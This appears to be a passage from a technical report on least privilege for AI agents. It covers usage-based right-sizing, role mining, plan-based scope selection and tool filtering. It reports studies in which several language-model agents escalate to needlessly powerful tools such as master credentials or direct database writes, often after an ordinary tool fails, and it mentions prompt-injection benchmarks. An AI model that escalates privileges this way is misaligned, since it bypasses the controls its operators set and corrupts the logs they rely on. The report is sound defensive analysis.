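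The company also needs a person to answer for the agent, because software can show that the agent has issued refunds every day but cannot take responsibility for the decision to let it issue them. SC Media suggests dividing that responsibility, so that data owners approve access to sensitive data, system owners approve administrative rights, and business process owners approve the access those processes require. Even critics of periodic reviews want to keep them in some form. Security Today does not propose replacing them, and Williams expects them to confirm what continuous monitoring has already found.

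A quarterly review is still useful for checking that each agent has a purpose and an owner, and that the company has carried out earlier removals. It should not be the main way to find unneeded permissions or the only time anyone checks them, since a new tool or the end of a project can make last month's answers wrong.

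## Cutting permissions by recorded use

A manager may not know which permissions an agent needs, but software can record which ones it uses. Right-sizing reduces an identity's permissions to the ones its logs show it has used, plus any that the company deliberately keeps. This avoids the main difficulty with reviews by managers, because nobody has to understand the agent's job. However, the logs can miss a permission that the agent will need next month, or include one that it used for no good reason.

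### The procedure

Right-sizing has seven steps:

1. Collect the identity's activity logs for a fixed period, called the observation window.
2. Map each logged call to the permissions it required.
3. Subtract the used permissions from the granted ones.
4. Exempt permissions that the identity rarely uses but needs.
5. Remove the rest.
6. Watch for denied calls.
7. Restore any permission whose removal blocked legitimate work.

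If G is the set of granted permissions, U the set used during the window and E the set of exemptions, then

removed permissions = G ∖ (U ∪ E)

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, so the company removes whatever is neither used nor exempt.

The mapping in the second step can be awkward because one action may require several permissions. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* gives the example of a person who edits a virtual machine in the web console. The console displays the machine's existing settings, so the person also uses the permission to read them. The logs must also be detailed enough to show what the agent did. If the support agent's customer database records only that the service account logged in, the company cannot tell whether the agent has ever exported contacts.

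Token Security's *How to Right-Size Cloud Permissions Without Breaking Workloads* (2026), a vendor's guide, recommends handling the later steps of a cut like a software release. The company making the cut first approves a way to reverse it, then tries it on a small part of the system and monitors denied calls.

Suppose the support agent's company had checked detailed logs every day and removed any permission unused for 90 days. The agent last read the contracts folder at the end of April, so it would have lost that access at the end of July, without anyone having to report that the contracts trial was over. It would have lost the e-mail and export rights, which it received in August and never used, at the end of October, and its access to the old ticket system just before the new year. An administrator would still have had to give the agent a smaller role, because it shares its current one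 with second-line staff, who may need the e-mail and export rights.

The agent's unneeded access over the year would have fallen from 21 permission-months to about 12. Those 12 would have remained because each of the four unneeded permissions would have stayed in place until the three-month window ran out.

### What the cloud providers' tools can see

Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer identity and access management (IAM) tools for the first three steps. The table compares Google's IAM recommender with Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer.

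| | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Observation window | At most 90 days | Set by the administrator, or fixed at 90 days in Security Hub |
| Level of detail | Single permissions | Whole services, and single actions where AWS tracks them |
| Main gaps | Roles granted with conditions, access control lists, Kubernetes permissions | Reading and writing of data, the right to pass on a role, access granted by a policy on the resource |
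| What counts as use | Includes testing whether one has a permission | Includes denied attempts to use a service |
| Removes permissions by itself | No | No |

By default, Google's tool needs 90 days of data before it recommends changing a role. Administrators can lower the minimum to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a project, although Google Cloud warns that this may make the recommendations less accurate. The tool suggests either removing the role or replacing it with one that has fewer permissions. If the company replaces it with one of Google's predefined roles, the identity usually keeps some permissions it has never used. A custom role can match actual use more closely, but the company has to maintain it.

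Google uses machine learning to choose the exemptions. Its model learns which permissions people tend to use together and which ones Google has bundled into the same role. If people who use permissions A and B usually also use C, the tool may keep C for someone who has used only A and B. This could preserve a permission that someone needs but hasn't used for three months. But a similar model for customer support software might keep the wrong permissions. Human staff who issue refunds probably also change customers' e-mail addresses, so the model could let a support agent keep its permission to change addresses when it only needs to issue refunds.

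AWS records when an identity last tried to use each service, going back at least 400 days. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the analyzer draws on these records, so it has the same gaps. When AWS introduced detection of unused permissions, it covered single actions for 200 services, according to InfoQ (2023). However, the tracked actions are administrative, such as creating or deleting a resource. For an agent that works with stored files, the records would show that it had used the storage service but not whether it had read or deleted files.

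The analyzer also cannot tell whether an agent needs iam:PassRole, a permission that lets an identity hand a role to a service, because AWS does not track its use. Bengtson and McPeak, in *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, describe the permission as very powerful and a common way for people to gain rights they were not given.

These gaps can leave an identity with too many permissions or too few, depending on how a company uses the logs. A list of unused permissions will not include untracked actions, so the identity keeps them even if it never uses them. If the company has AWS write a new policy from the logs, the policy will omit untracked actions that the identity needs, and someone has to add them by hand or the work may stop. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* lists iam:PassRole and the reading and writing of data among the omissions.

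The broad definitions of use matter more for agents than for most programs. An agent that checks its permissions before starting a task could make every permission it tests in Google Cloud look used. An attacker's activity also counts as use. When the thief exported Cloudflare's support cases with the Drift token, a right-sizing tool would have classified the permission as in active use.

Each tool also covers only its own cloud. The support agent's refund and export rights are in the company's customer database, so the company would need that database's logs or a record of the agent's tool calls to see whether the agent uses them.

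### Automatic removal at Netflix

Netflix automated the removal of unused permissions years before AI agents became common. In *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018), McPeak describes Repokid, the tool he developed for the company. Every new application received default permissions for common tasks. Repokid monitored which ones the application used and, after a certain time, removed the rest from its policy.

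Bengtson and McPeak estimate that the default set covered 90% to 95% of cases. Netflix deliberately made the set too broad, expecting to trim it later. An application no longer in use would gradually lose all its permissions, including any that an attacker could have gained through a forgotten program that was still running.

To handle mistakes, Netflix let developers postpone or block a change, and the security team could restore an application's earlier permissions with one click. If a developer asked for a permission back, the team granted it after a quick conversation instead of a full review. An unnecessary grant would not last, because Repokid would remove the permission again if the application didn't use it.

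According to the abstract of a talk by McPeak, the removals required no manual effort from developers or the security team. That seems slightly overstated, since people still had to restore permissions and review applications that needed theirs only occasionally, which Netflix excluded from automatic removal. McPeak says there were relatively few of these applications, but that may not be true at a company whose agents take on whatever work comes up.

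Netflix's *Repokid* removes permissions for services that a role has not used, according to its documentation. Because it checks use by service and not by individual action, an application that only reads files could keep the right to delete them. The process would eventually produce the "perfect least-privilege policies" that McPeak describes only if the logs distinguished reading files from deleting them.

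### How long to watch

The choice of observation window determines how often right-sizing removes something the agent needs. Suppose an agent needs a permission λ times a year on average, at random and independent times. The chance that it does not use the permission during a window of W days is

P(no use) = e^(−λW/365)

The table gives this chance for four windows. Seven days is the example period in AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity*, and 400 days is the minimum history AWS keeps for most services.

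| Average need | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 98% | 92% | 78% | 33% |
| Once a quarter | 93% | 72% | 37% | 1% |
| Once a month | 79% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Once a week | 37% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A 90-day window is reasonable for permissions the agent needs every month, but it misses more than a third of those it needs every quarter. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, the company would have to observe the agent for about nine months for a quarterly need and three years for a yearly one, and few agents will keep the same job for that long.

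These percentages describe a single check. In Security Hub, where AWS collects security findings, AWS repeats the analysis every 24 hours, which gives it many more opportunities to find a long gap. Each time the agent uses a permission, the next use comes more than 90 days later with probability e^(−90λ/365). The expected number of mistaken flags per year is therefore

λ × e^(−90λ/365)

On average, a permission needed once a year would be flagged 0.8 times a year, one needed quarterly 1.5 times, and one needed monthly 0.6 times. If the company automatically removed every flagged permission and restored it at the next request, an agent would lose even a permission it needed monthly about every 19 months. It would lose permissions needed quarterly most often, because those needed less often have fewer gaps to flag and those needed more often rarely go unused for 90 days.

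Scheduled tasks are different because they do not happen at random. If the agent produces a report on the last day of every month, it uses the permission at least once every 31 days, so a 90-day window always includes a use. If it produces the report on the last day of every quarter, the gaps last 90 to 92 days, and a company that checks daily could remove the permission a day or two before the report is due. Extending the window to 100 days would prevent this.

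An annual task does not appear in a 90-day window for about nine months of the year. Google's tool cannot look back any further, so the company would have to exempt the permission. A 400-day window would include the task if the logs cover the permission in enough detail. This is easier with agents because their scheduled jobs are usually recorded in the software that starts them. The company can read the schedule and exempt the permissions each job needs without waiting for the job to run.

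Other needs are rare and follow no schedule. The support agent might need access to product serial numbers only if the company recalls a product. No practical observation window would show this need, so somebody who understands the business has to exempt the permission. AWS's guidance for agent roles, *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, recommends combining automated analysis with human review, partly because upcoming work may still require an unused permission.

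A longer window also leaves excess access in place for longer. With a 400-day window, the support agent would have kept all four excessive rights throughout its first year. The company would have avoided some mistaken removals but gained nothing from right-sizing that year. A short window may make sense for powerful permissions that are easy to restore, and a longer one for harmless permissions whose loss would stop important work.

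### How much access goes unused

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. In that study, 99.8% of the workflows had more privilege than they needed.

Both figures are several years old, and neither is about AI agents. For the first, the paper cites a March 2023 post on Microsoft's security blog, which reported findings from that year's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The second comes from a paper by Koishybayev and colleagues, presented at the 2022 USENIX Security conference. No newer measurement of similar breadth seems to have replaced the 1%, and Token Security still quoted it in July 2026.

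A figure like 1% depends heavily on how one calculates it. Suppose a company has one administrator with 13,750 permissions who uses 138 of them, and nine small programs with 15 permissions each that use them all. Together, the ten identities use 2% of their permissions, but averaging their individual percentages gives 90%. Cloud providers offer thousands of permissions, so a few very broad grants can dominate the total even if most identities have little excess.

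The 99.8% figure has the opposite limitation because it counts workflows rather than permissions. A workflow with one unnecessary permission counts the same as one that can do everything. Almost all of these scripts had excess permissions, but the figure doesn't measure how much excess each one had.

The share of unused permissions also differs from the share of excess permissions, because it includes permissions that the identity will need after the window closes and omits those it used but did not need. A company that removed every unused permission because of the 1% figure would probably soon find that it needed some of them.

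### From recommendation to removal

There is much less evidence on which permissions companies remove than on which they could remove. *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* (Moolrajani, 2023) gives one of the few examples with numbers. Moolrajani led security engineering at Motive, and his conference slides show three rounds of cuts to the permissions of one role for quality assurance staff.

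| Round | Permissions removed | Permissions left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | – | 763 |
| Types of resource that nobody used | 145 | 618 |
| Other permissions that nobody used | 142 | 476 |
| Permissions that people rarely used | 190 | 286 |

The role lost 63% of its permissions, compared with 1.2% of entitlements in the quarterly review campaign that Groll and colleagues studied. The comparison is hardly fair, because Moolrajani may have chosen the role for its dramatic result, and it had probably never been thoroughly cleaned up. It still shows how much more a company can remove when it starts from usage data and does not ask managers to justify each cut.

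The third round goes beyond ordinary right-sizing, since staff had used all 190 of those permissions at least once. Moolrajani scores each permission by how widely and how often people use it:

utilisation = (median days used / days observed) × (people who used it / people in the role)

If two of ten people use a permission, typically on nine days out of 90, its utilisation is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Moolrajani's weekly job would cut it, because it is 98% underused and the threshold is 90%. This makes some sense for a role with many members, because the two who need the permission can receive it separately. But an agent with its own service account is the only member of its role, so the same rule would remove any permission it used on fewer than nine days in 90. The support agent could lose permission to issue refunds if customers asked for them only every two weeks.

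Moolrajani does not report how long the smaller role stayed in use or how many permissions staff asked to have back. McPeak's interview gives no counts of removals or reversals at Netflix. So there is no published basis for estimating how often right-sizing breaks something, although both companies must have had some idea.

Many recommendations to remove permissions may never be carried out. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* claims that most programmes to reduce cloud permissions stall between finding unused permissions and removing them. It offers no data, and Sonrai sells a way to fix the problem. But AWS, which has no obvious interest in criticising the use of its own tool, also warns in its guidance that automated analysis alone "produces findings no one acts on". It recommends reviewing the findings every week and turning them into change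 requests.

Like managers in access reviews, administrators may hesitate to remove a permission because they could be blamed for an outage. Usage data should make them more confident about a removal, but they can still leave the recommendation unopened.

The providers could measure how often this happens. Google creates a log entry whenever someone applies or dismisses a recommendation, and InfoQ reports that Access Analyzer sorts its findings into active, resolved and archived. They could use these records to calculate the share of flagged permissions that customers removed and how long the removals took. Neither provider seems to have published these figures.

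Measuring reversals would take longer. If a company wrongly removes a permission that the agent needs about once a year, there is only a 22% chance that the agent will need it within 90 days. Few complaints in the first three months would therefore be weak evidence that the agent can still do its rare tasks.

### Why an agent's use does not prove need

McPeak argues that anything Repokid leaves in place "is, by definition, actually used by the application". For a conventional program, use is fairly good evidence of need, because a developer wrote the call for a reason and the program makes it in the same circumstances every time. An agent, however, chooses among the available tools while it works, and it may choose one more powerful than the task requires.

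Yang and colleagues built 544 scenarios that test this directly, and six of eleven models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. Three of its tools make the change through the normal personnel process, with validation, notifications and an audit log. The other three bypass that process, for example by writing directly to the employee database or by updating every company directory with master credentials.

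Yang and colleagues made sure that the more powerful tools were never necessary. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, had to agree that each of the six tools could complete the task alone. Two people with experience in AI safety then checked every scenario, and the researchers discarded those in which an ordinary tool was inadequate or the difference in privilege was unclear.

If an agent kept choosing to write directly to the database, its log would show that it used the database permission and never used the personnel process. Even with an accurate log and a correctly calculated list, right-sizing would then keep the more dangerous permission and remove the safer one, leaving the agent with only the wrong way of doing its job.

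The published rates may understate how often such entries appear in a log, because Yang and colleagues count a high-privilege call only if the agent has not yet tried all three ordinary tools. They do not count a call made with master credentials after each ordinary tool has returned one temporary error, although any of those tools would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the scenarios with eight models and counted every high-privilege call. The last column of the table shows the results when they told the agent to prefer low privilege and labelled each tool with its privilege level.

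| Share of scenarios with a high-privilege call | Before trying all ordinary tools | At any point | At any point, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
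| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

Kimi K2.5 left a record of unnecessary access in 87% of scenarios, although it looks fairly cautious in the first column. A right-sizing tool would have counted all of these unnecessary calls as use.

Rates in practice are probably lower, because the ordinary tools failed on the first attempt in every scenario. When Parkinson and colleagues switched the failures off, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. They did not test the five larger models this way. The results also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 55.9% in the original study but 12.9% in the repeat, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist.

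Even a low rate of unnecessary calls can make a log misleading, because right-sizing usually treats a single use as proof of need. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool as its first call, before anything had failed, in 0.9% of scenarios. If the support agent did so at the same rate and handled 500 tickets during the window, it would have about a 99% chance of making at least one unnecessary call (1 − e^(−4.5)). This is a rough illustration, since many tickets would give the agent no high-privilege alternative to choose. A longer window helps to catch rare needs, but it also gives the agent more time to make an unnecessary call that preserves an excessive permission.

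Ignoring rare uses, as Moolrajani does, would exclude many of these accidental uses but also some real needs. Checking what happened just before each use would be better. Parkinson and colleagues describe a scenario in which Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. It tried one ordinary tool, received an error and immediately switched to a more powerful one. A company could search its logs for permissions that an agent uses only after a narrower tool has failed, and consider removing them even though they have been used.

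Instructions and labels can also make the log a better guide. With both in place, the share of scenarios with any high-privilege call fell for all eight models. In the publishing scenario, Qwen3.5-397B retried the ordinary tool, and the call succeeded. Labels alone helped less, because most models that escalated less quickly still escalated in the end. DeepSeek-v3.2 made high-privilege calls in 71.3% of scenarios with labels, up from 62.9% without them. Adding irrelevant information to the tool descriptions, such as response times, did not help any model, so the improvement came from the privilege information in the labels.

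Neither measure stops an agent from using a permission it holds, and both can affect how much work it finishes. Llama-3.1-8B completed 82% of scenarios without guidance but only 54% with the instruction and labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few high-privilege calls partly because it usually stopped and reported the errors, and it completed only about a fifth of scenarios.

How agents respond to errors also affects the last steps of right-sizing. If the company removes a permission by mistake, the agent's next attempt to use it fails. A conventional program would probably stop, and somebody would notice, but an agent might look for another way to finish. Nobody seems to have tested whether models react to a refused permission as they do to the temporary faults in these scenarios. Still, the company should check what the agent does after each denied call as well as count the denials. If the agent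 switches to another permission that it should not have, the next analysis will list that permission as in use.

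## Deriving permission sets from assignments and logs

Right-sizing deals with one identity at a time, whereas entitlement mining uses algorithms to derive roles or access rules from the permissions that many identities hold or from logs of what they have used. A company that keeps adding agents could then give each new one a ready-made role instead of a copy of somebody's access. The quality of the role depends on whether the data reflect what agents need or only what administrators once gave them.

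### The role-mining problem

Role mining starts from a matrix M with a row for each identity and a column for each permission. A cell is 1 if the identity holds the permission and 0 if it does not. *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) describes the task as splitting M into two matrices:

M = A ⊗ R

A records which identities have which roles, and R records which permissions each role contains. The sign ⊗ denotes a Boolean product, so an identity has a permission if at least one of its roles contains it.

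Giving every identity its own role would always reproduce the matrix, so the aim is to use as few roles as possible. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) credits Vaidya and colleagues with first stating the problem and showing that finding the smallest number of roles is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case in reasonable time, so programs often return a good solution that may not use the fewest roles.

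An exact solution also reproduces every mistake in the matrix, so other versions of the problem let some cells differ. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) assumes that a hidden set of proper roles produced most of the assignments and that an unknown number are exceptions. An administrator can then concentrate on the exceptions, which takes far fewer checks than reviewing every cell.

### Five agents and six permissions

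Suppose a company has five agents that handle customer requests. In the table, "used" means the agent used the permission in the past 90 days, "idle" means it holds the permission but did not use it in that time, and a dash means it does not hold the permission.

| Agent | Read tickets | Read help articles | Reply to tickets | Read orders | Issue refunds | Export contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
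| Triage | used | – | – | – | – | idle |
| Answers | used | used | used | – | – | idle |
| Refunds | used | – | – | used | used | idle |
| Returns | used | – | – | used | idle | idle |
| All-round | used | used | used | used | used | used |

No agent needs to export contacts, but each needs everything else it holds. Five of the 20 entitlements are therefore excessive, an excess share of 25%.

A program that mines the assignments makes no distinction between "used" and "idle". It can reproduce all 20 entitlements with three roles:

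- a common role for all five agents, with the rights to read tickets and export contacts
- an answering role, with the rights to read help articles and reply to tickets
- a refund role, with the rights to read orders and issue refunds.

An exact solution needs at least three roles, and every three-role solution includes this common role. The triage agent holds only those two permissions, so it needs a role that contains nothing else.

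Mining has put the right to export contacts, a result of permission creep, into the role that every agent gets, so the company's sixth agent will probably receive it on its first day. A reviewer who compares the agents will see nothing odd, and searching the matrix for exceptions would not reveal the problem either, because every agent holds the permission.

The common role makes the mistake easy to correct, because an administrator can eliminate all five excessive entitlements by removing the export right from the role once. But the administrator has to learn from some other source that nobody needs the right.

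### The same agents, mined from their use

If the program mines the usage log instead, it counts only the cells marked "used" as 1, and four of the five export rights disappear. The all-round agent keeps its export right because it exported the contact list once, after an order lookup failed. Needless tool choices like this also distort right-sizing. The returns agent loses the right to issue refunds because none of its customers was due one in those 90 days.

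Reproducing this matrix exactly takes five roles, as many as there are agents. If the company insists on three, the program's result will differ from the log in at least two cells, and several such results are possible. The table compares two of them with the exact solutions.

| What the program mines | Roles | Permissions wrongly kept | Permissions wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments, exactly | 3 | 5 | 0 |
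| Use, exactly | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Use, with two differing cells (solution A) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Use, with two differing cells (solution B) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Solution A has a common role for reading tickets and the same answering and refund roles as before. It removes the all-round agent's export permission and restores the returns agent's refund permission, so every agent has exactly the permissions it needs.

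Solution B also removes the export right, but it grants the right to read tickets only through three specialised roles, none of which fits the triage agent. That agent loses its only useful permission and stops working. Counting differing cells alone gives no reason to prefer A. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) points out that the standard measure does not distinguish a permission that an identity loses from one that it wrongly gains.

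### Rules instead of roles

A mining program can also look for rules based on attributes, such as "agents in the refunds team may issue refunds for orders under €100". It searches for conditions that match the existing grants or the logged calls. A rule can cover agents that do not exist yet and can limit the target of a call, which a plain role cannot. However, it can also spread a mistake to every agent it covers. In the example, the rule "customer service agents may export contacts" would fit the assignments perfectly.

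Kern, Baumer and colleagues note in *Optimization of Access Control Policies* that attribute-based policies are more flexible than roles but have been difficult to adopt because administrators find the added complexity hard to follow. Attributes can also be too coarse for agents. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses an agent's department to cap its access, so an engineering agent may read databases and a legal agent may not. But an engineering agent gets the same cap whether it is summarising a README file or investigating a production failure, so the design needs further sources to narrow access for each task.

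*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives finer rules from logs of a staging period, during which people use the agent normally. The software then writes a policy for each tool that limits the values the tool will accept. For instance, the policy can allow any e-mail address at the company's own domain instead of listing each permitted address. The software also builds a graph of permitted sequences, in which one tool may follow another only if it did so in at least one staging run.

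The graph could catch an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an e-mail, even if the agent is allowed to do each separately. It could also block harmless work. If no order lookup failed during staging, immediately retrying a failed one might count as a violation.

Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging, and suggest using a frequency threshold or manual review to exclude rare inputs. A threshold would remove the all-round agent's single export but, as in right-sizing, could also remove a rare legitimate use. Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two agent applications and report that it detected malicious inputs while the agents kept working normally.

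### What a history of grants adds

Transaction logs record when somebody granted or removed access, not when an identity used it. They can show how an identity got its access, which a matrix does not. If the log showed that all five agents received the export right from a default template on the day they were created, and that nobody ever requested it, an administrator would have a reason to question the right.

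The best evidence on this is the pharmaceutical study in Kern's dissertation, which used such a history to identify 1,157 unusual role assignments. Nobody established how many were excessive, so the study gives no error rate for the method.

The method would probably find less among agents, because no personnel record shows when their tasks change. The log would show when the support agent gained access to the contracts folder, but not when the trial ended. The e-mail and export rights would have no entries of their own, because they were granted as part of the refund role.

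### Small changes or a new policy

Many mining algorithms build a complete set of roles from scratch. Kern and colleagues distinguish this from maintenance, which improves parts of an existing policy and leaves the rest in place. They say that regenerating the whole policy at regular intervals assumes that a program can produce good enough policies without human involvement.

The five agents show why that is a strong assumption. If the returns agent issued one refund in the next 90 days and nothing else changed, the exact solution would fall from five roles to four, because the rights to read orders and issue refunds would again go together. An administrator would have to approve a new set of roles even though no agent's job had changed. With a larger matrix, one new log entry could rearrange unrelated roles.

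Researchers call the alternative minimal perturbation, which means changing as little of the existing policy as possible. For the five agents, the program would propose only removing the export right from the common role, and would show that just one agent had used that right, and only once. A person can understand, check and reverse that proposal. However, small corrections may never fix a policy whose roles were badly designed.

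### Calculating permissions from an agent's plan

Mining requires a history, which a new agent doesn't have. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's plan for a task, which lists the calls it intends to make, and the service's published table of OAuth scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as read-only access to a mailbox, that covers a fixed group of calls.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. In Google Calendar, scopes on different branches of the hierarchy can authorise 24 of the 37 available calls. MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. If xᵥ is 1 when the solver selects scope v and 0 when it does not, the solver minimises

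Σᵥ cost(v) × xᵥ

on condition that the selected scopes cover every planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many calls it authorises. The user then approves or refuses the result, and the software blocks any call outside the approved scopes.

The solution minimises this formula, but it may not minimise the number of different calls permitted. Suppose two narrow scopes authorise five calls each, four of them shared, and a broader scope authorises the same six different calls plus two others. If each scope is weighted by its number of calls, the two narrow scopes total ten and the broad one totals eight. The solver would pick the broad scope, although it permits two more calls than the narrow pair.

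Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. For comparison, they gave five language models the same plans and tables and asked them to choose the scopes. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. When plans involved several applications, GPT-5's scopes allowed 1.12 times as many calls as MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many.

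These percentages measure disagreement with MiniScope's own solver, so they don't give an error rate for MiniScope. They also don't measure whether the agent planned to use a suitable tool. If an agent plans to use a needlessly powerful tool, the solver calculates the scopes that tool needs, and only the user's refusal can prevent the agent from getting them.

Zhu and colleagues used the same solver to compare the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support the connectors' tools. Six of the nine connectors they compared requested more permissions than their tools needed.

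| Connector | Calls allowed by the requested permissions | Calls allowed by the smallest set | Share in excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 36% |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 | 40% |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 9% |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors could modify and delete items, although the product described them as read-only. These figures are more informative than the surveys because they are counts of permissions rather than opinions. The excess permissions existed as soon as a user connected the service, so they aren't creep in the strict sense. The companies may have changed the connectors since December 2025.

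### When there is no single smallest set

Some tasks have more than one minimal permission set. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, about 30% to 33% of tasks had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other. The share was 3.2% for the comparable Google tasks.

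Either of two scopes is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One authorises 286 calls across ten services and includes the right to change data, while the other authorises 565 calls across 27 services but is read-only. The choice depends on whether the company worries more about altered or leaked data.

A solver such as MiniScope uses a formula to choose between minimal grants, and the user never sees the other option. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Language models are not a reliable substitute for the approver's judgement. Six leading models made 1,708 choices from lists that mixed minimal and larger grants, and they picked a minimal one 99% of the time. But in 22% of the choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

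### Filtering tools and testing their removal

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts with the agent's source code and run logs. It lists the tools it finds in the code, prompts the agent to use each one, and checks the logs to confirm that the tool exists. It then labels tools that change something as high-risk and read-only tools as low-risk.

At every step, the agent proposes its next calls. If all of them are low-risk, it may use any low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it may use only the tools it proposed, and a language model judges each call against a summary of the task so far. If the proposal is mixed, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

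Across 500 test agents, AgenTRIM missed about three in every 1,000 tools the agents had and listed none they didn't have. This test did not measure whether it can tell which tools an agent needs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing planted instructions, Betser and colleagues report fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks with AgenTRIM's filter than without it. Runs with the filter took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

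The agents used only about a quarter of the tools that AgenTRIM left open to them, and all the unused tools were low-risk. The default labels would therefore leave the support agent with some excess permissions. Changing e-mail addresses and writing to the old ticket system would count as high-risk, but the agent could still read contracts and export contacts because those actions only retrieve data. The company would have to relabel them to restrict them.

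Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to find out what an agent needs by experiment. They run a task in a test environment with and without a tool, and define the tool's necessity as

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

Measuring how much the success rate falls when a tool is removed can correct a misleading log. If an agent keeps using master credentials when an ordinary tool would do, removing the credentials leaves the success rate unchanged, so their necessity is zero. The ordinary tool's necessity is also zero while the agent has the credentials, but the company cannot remove both because the agent needs one of them. PRISM therefore estimates the success rate for whole sets of tools, and it gives extra weight to removing dangerous ones.

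Testing every combination of tools is impractical, since 20 tools form more than a million sets. Luo and colleagues ran 512 experiments on each of three benchmarks and trained a model to predict the results for the other combinations. PRISM groups similar tasks into roles and assigns a new task to a role based on its description. When a task could fit two roles, PRISM grants only the tools both roles include and asks the user about the others, which happened in 6.8% of sessions.

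The tests covered 325 tasks and 160 tools. The average role had 78.3% fewer tools than full access, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks. PRISM correctly classified whether a tool was necessary 88.7% of the time. That figure counts tools wrongly kept and tools wrongly withheld alike, though the consequences are very different. The results are averages for four models from 2024, and a newer model might need different tools for the same task.

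### Whether agents produce enough stable data

More records do not always provide better evidence of which permissions an agent needs, even though an agent can generate more in a week than an employee does in a year. Abaev and colleagues note that an agent may respond differently to identical inputs, so its log partly reflects chance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adds that general-purpose agents handle very different kinds of tasks, so it is hard to say which permissions each agent needs.

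Role mining also works best when many identities do similar jobs, but a company may have five agents with five different jobs. Identical copies of an agent would add rows to the matrix but little information. If all the copies run on the same model, they may all tend to choose an overly powerful tool, and the program would treat their agreement as evidence that the job requires it.

The columns of the matrix also change as new tools appear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Logs collected before a tool existed cannot show whether an agent needs it.

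It is hard to judge from published work how serious these problems are. Zhu and colleagues used invented requests because few real ones are public, and Xu notes that no public record shows which tasks deployed agents actually receive. A company with its own logs can do better. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next task will need a combination of permissions that has not occurred before:

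P(new combination) ≈ combinations seen exactly once / tasks observed

If the support agent handled 500 tickets and 20 combinations occurred only once, about 4% of future tickets would need a combination that isn't in the log. A policy that allowed only the recorded combinations would block those tickets. If only one combination had occurred once, the policy would block about 0.2% of tickets, and the company could rely on the log with more confidence.

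The estimate assumes that future tickets will resemble past ones and that the agent will handle them the same way, so the company would have to start it again whenever it gives the agent a new task, adds a tool or changes the model. An agent with one narrow job may run long enough between such changes to provide useful data, but if an agent's work changes every few weeks, most of its log would cover tasks it no longer does.

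## Continuous review and permissions that expire

If an agent's work changes before its logs can show what it does, a company can review the agent's access more often or grant access that expires automatically. People often call both approaches "continuous", although they work differently. The table compares three proposals.

| Proposal | What starts the check or removal | Who decides | If nobody responds |
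|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based review | A date, which comes sooner for riskier agents | A reviewer | The access normally stays |
| Event-triggered review | A change, such as a new tool or a security alert | A reviewer | The access normally stays |
| Expiring access | The end of a task or a set period | Whoever sets the limit when granting the access | The access ends |

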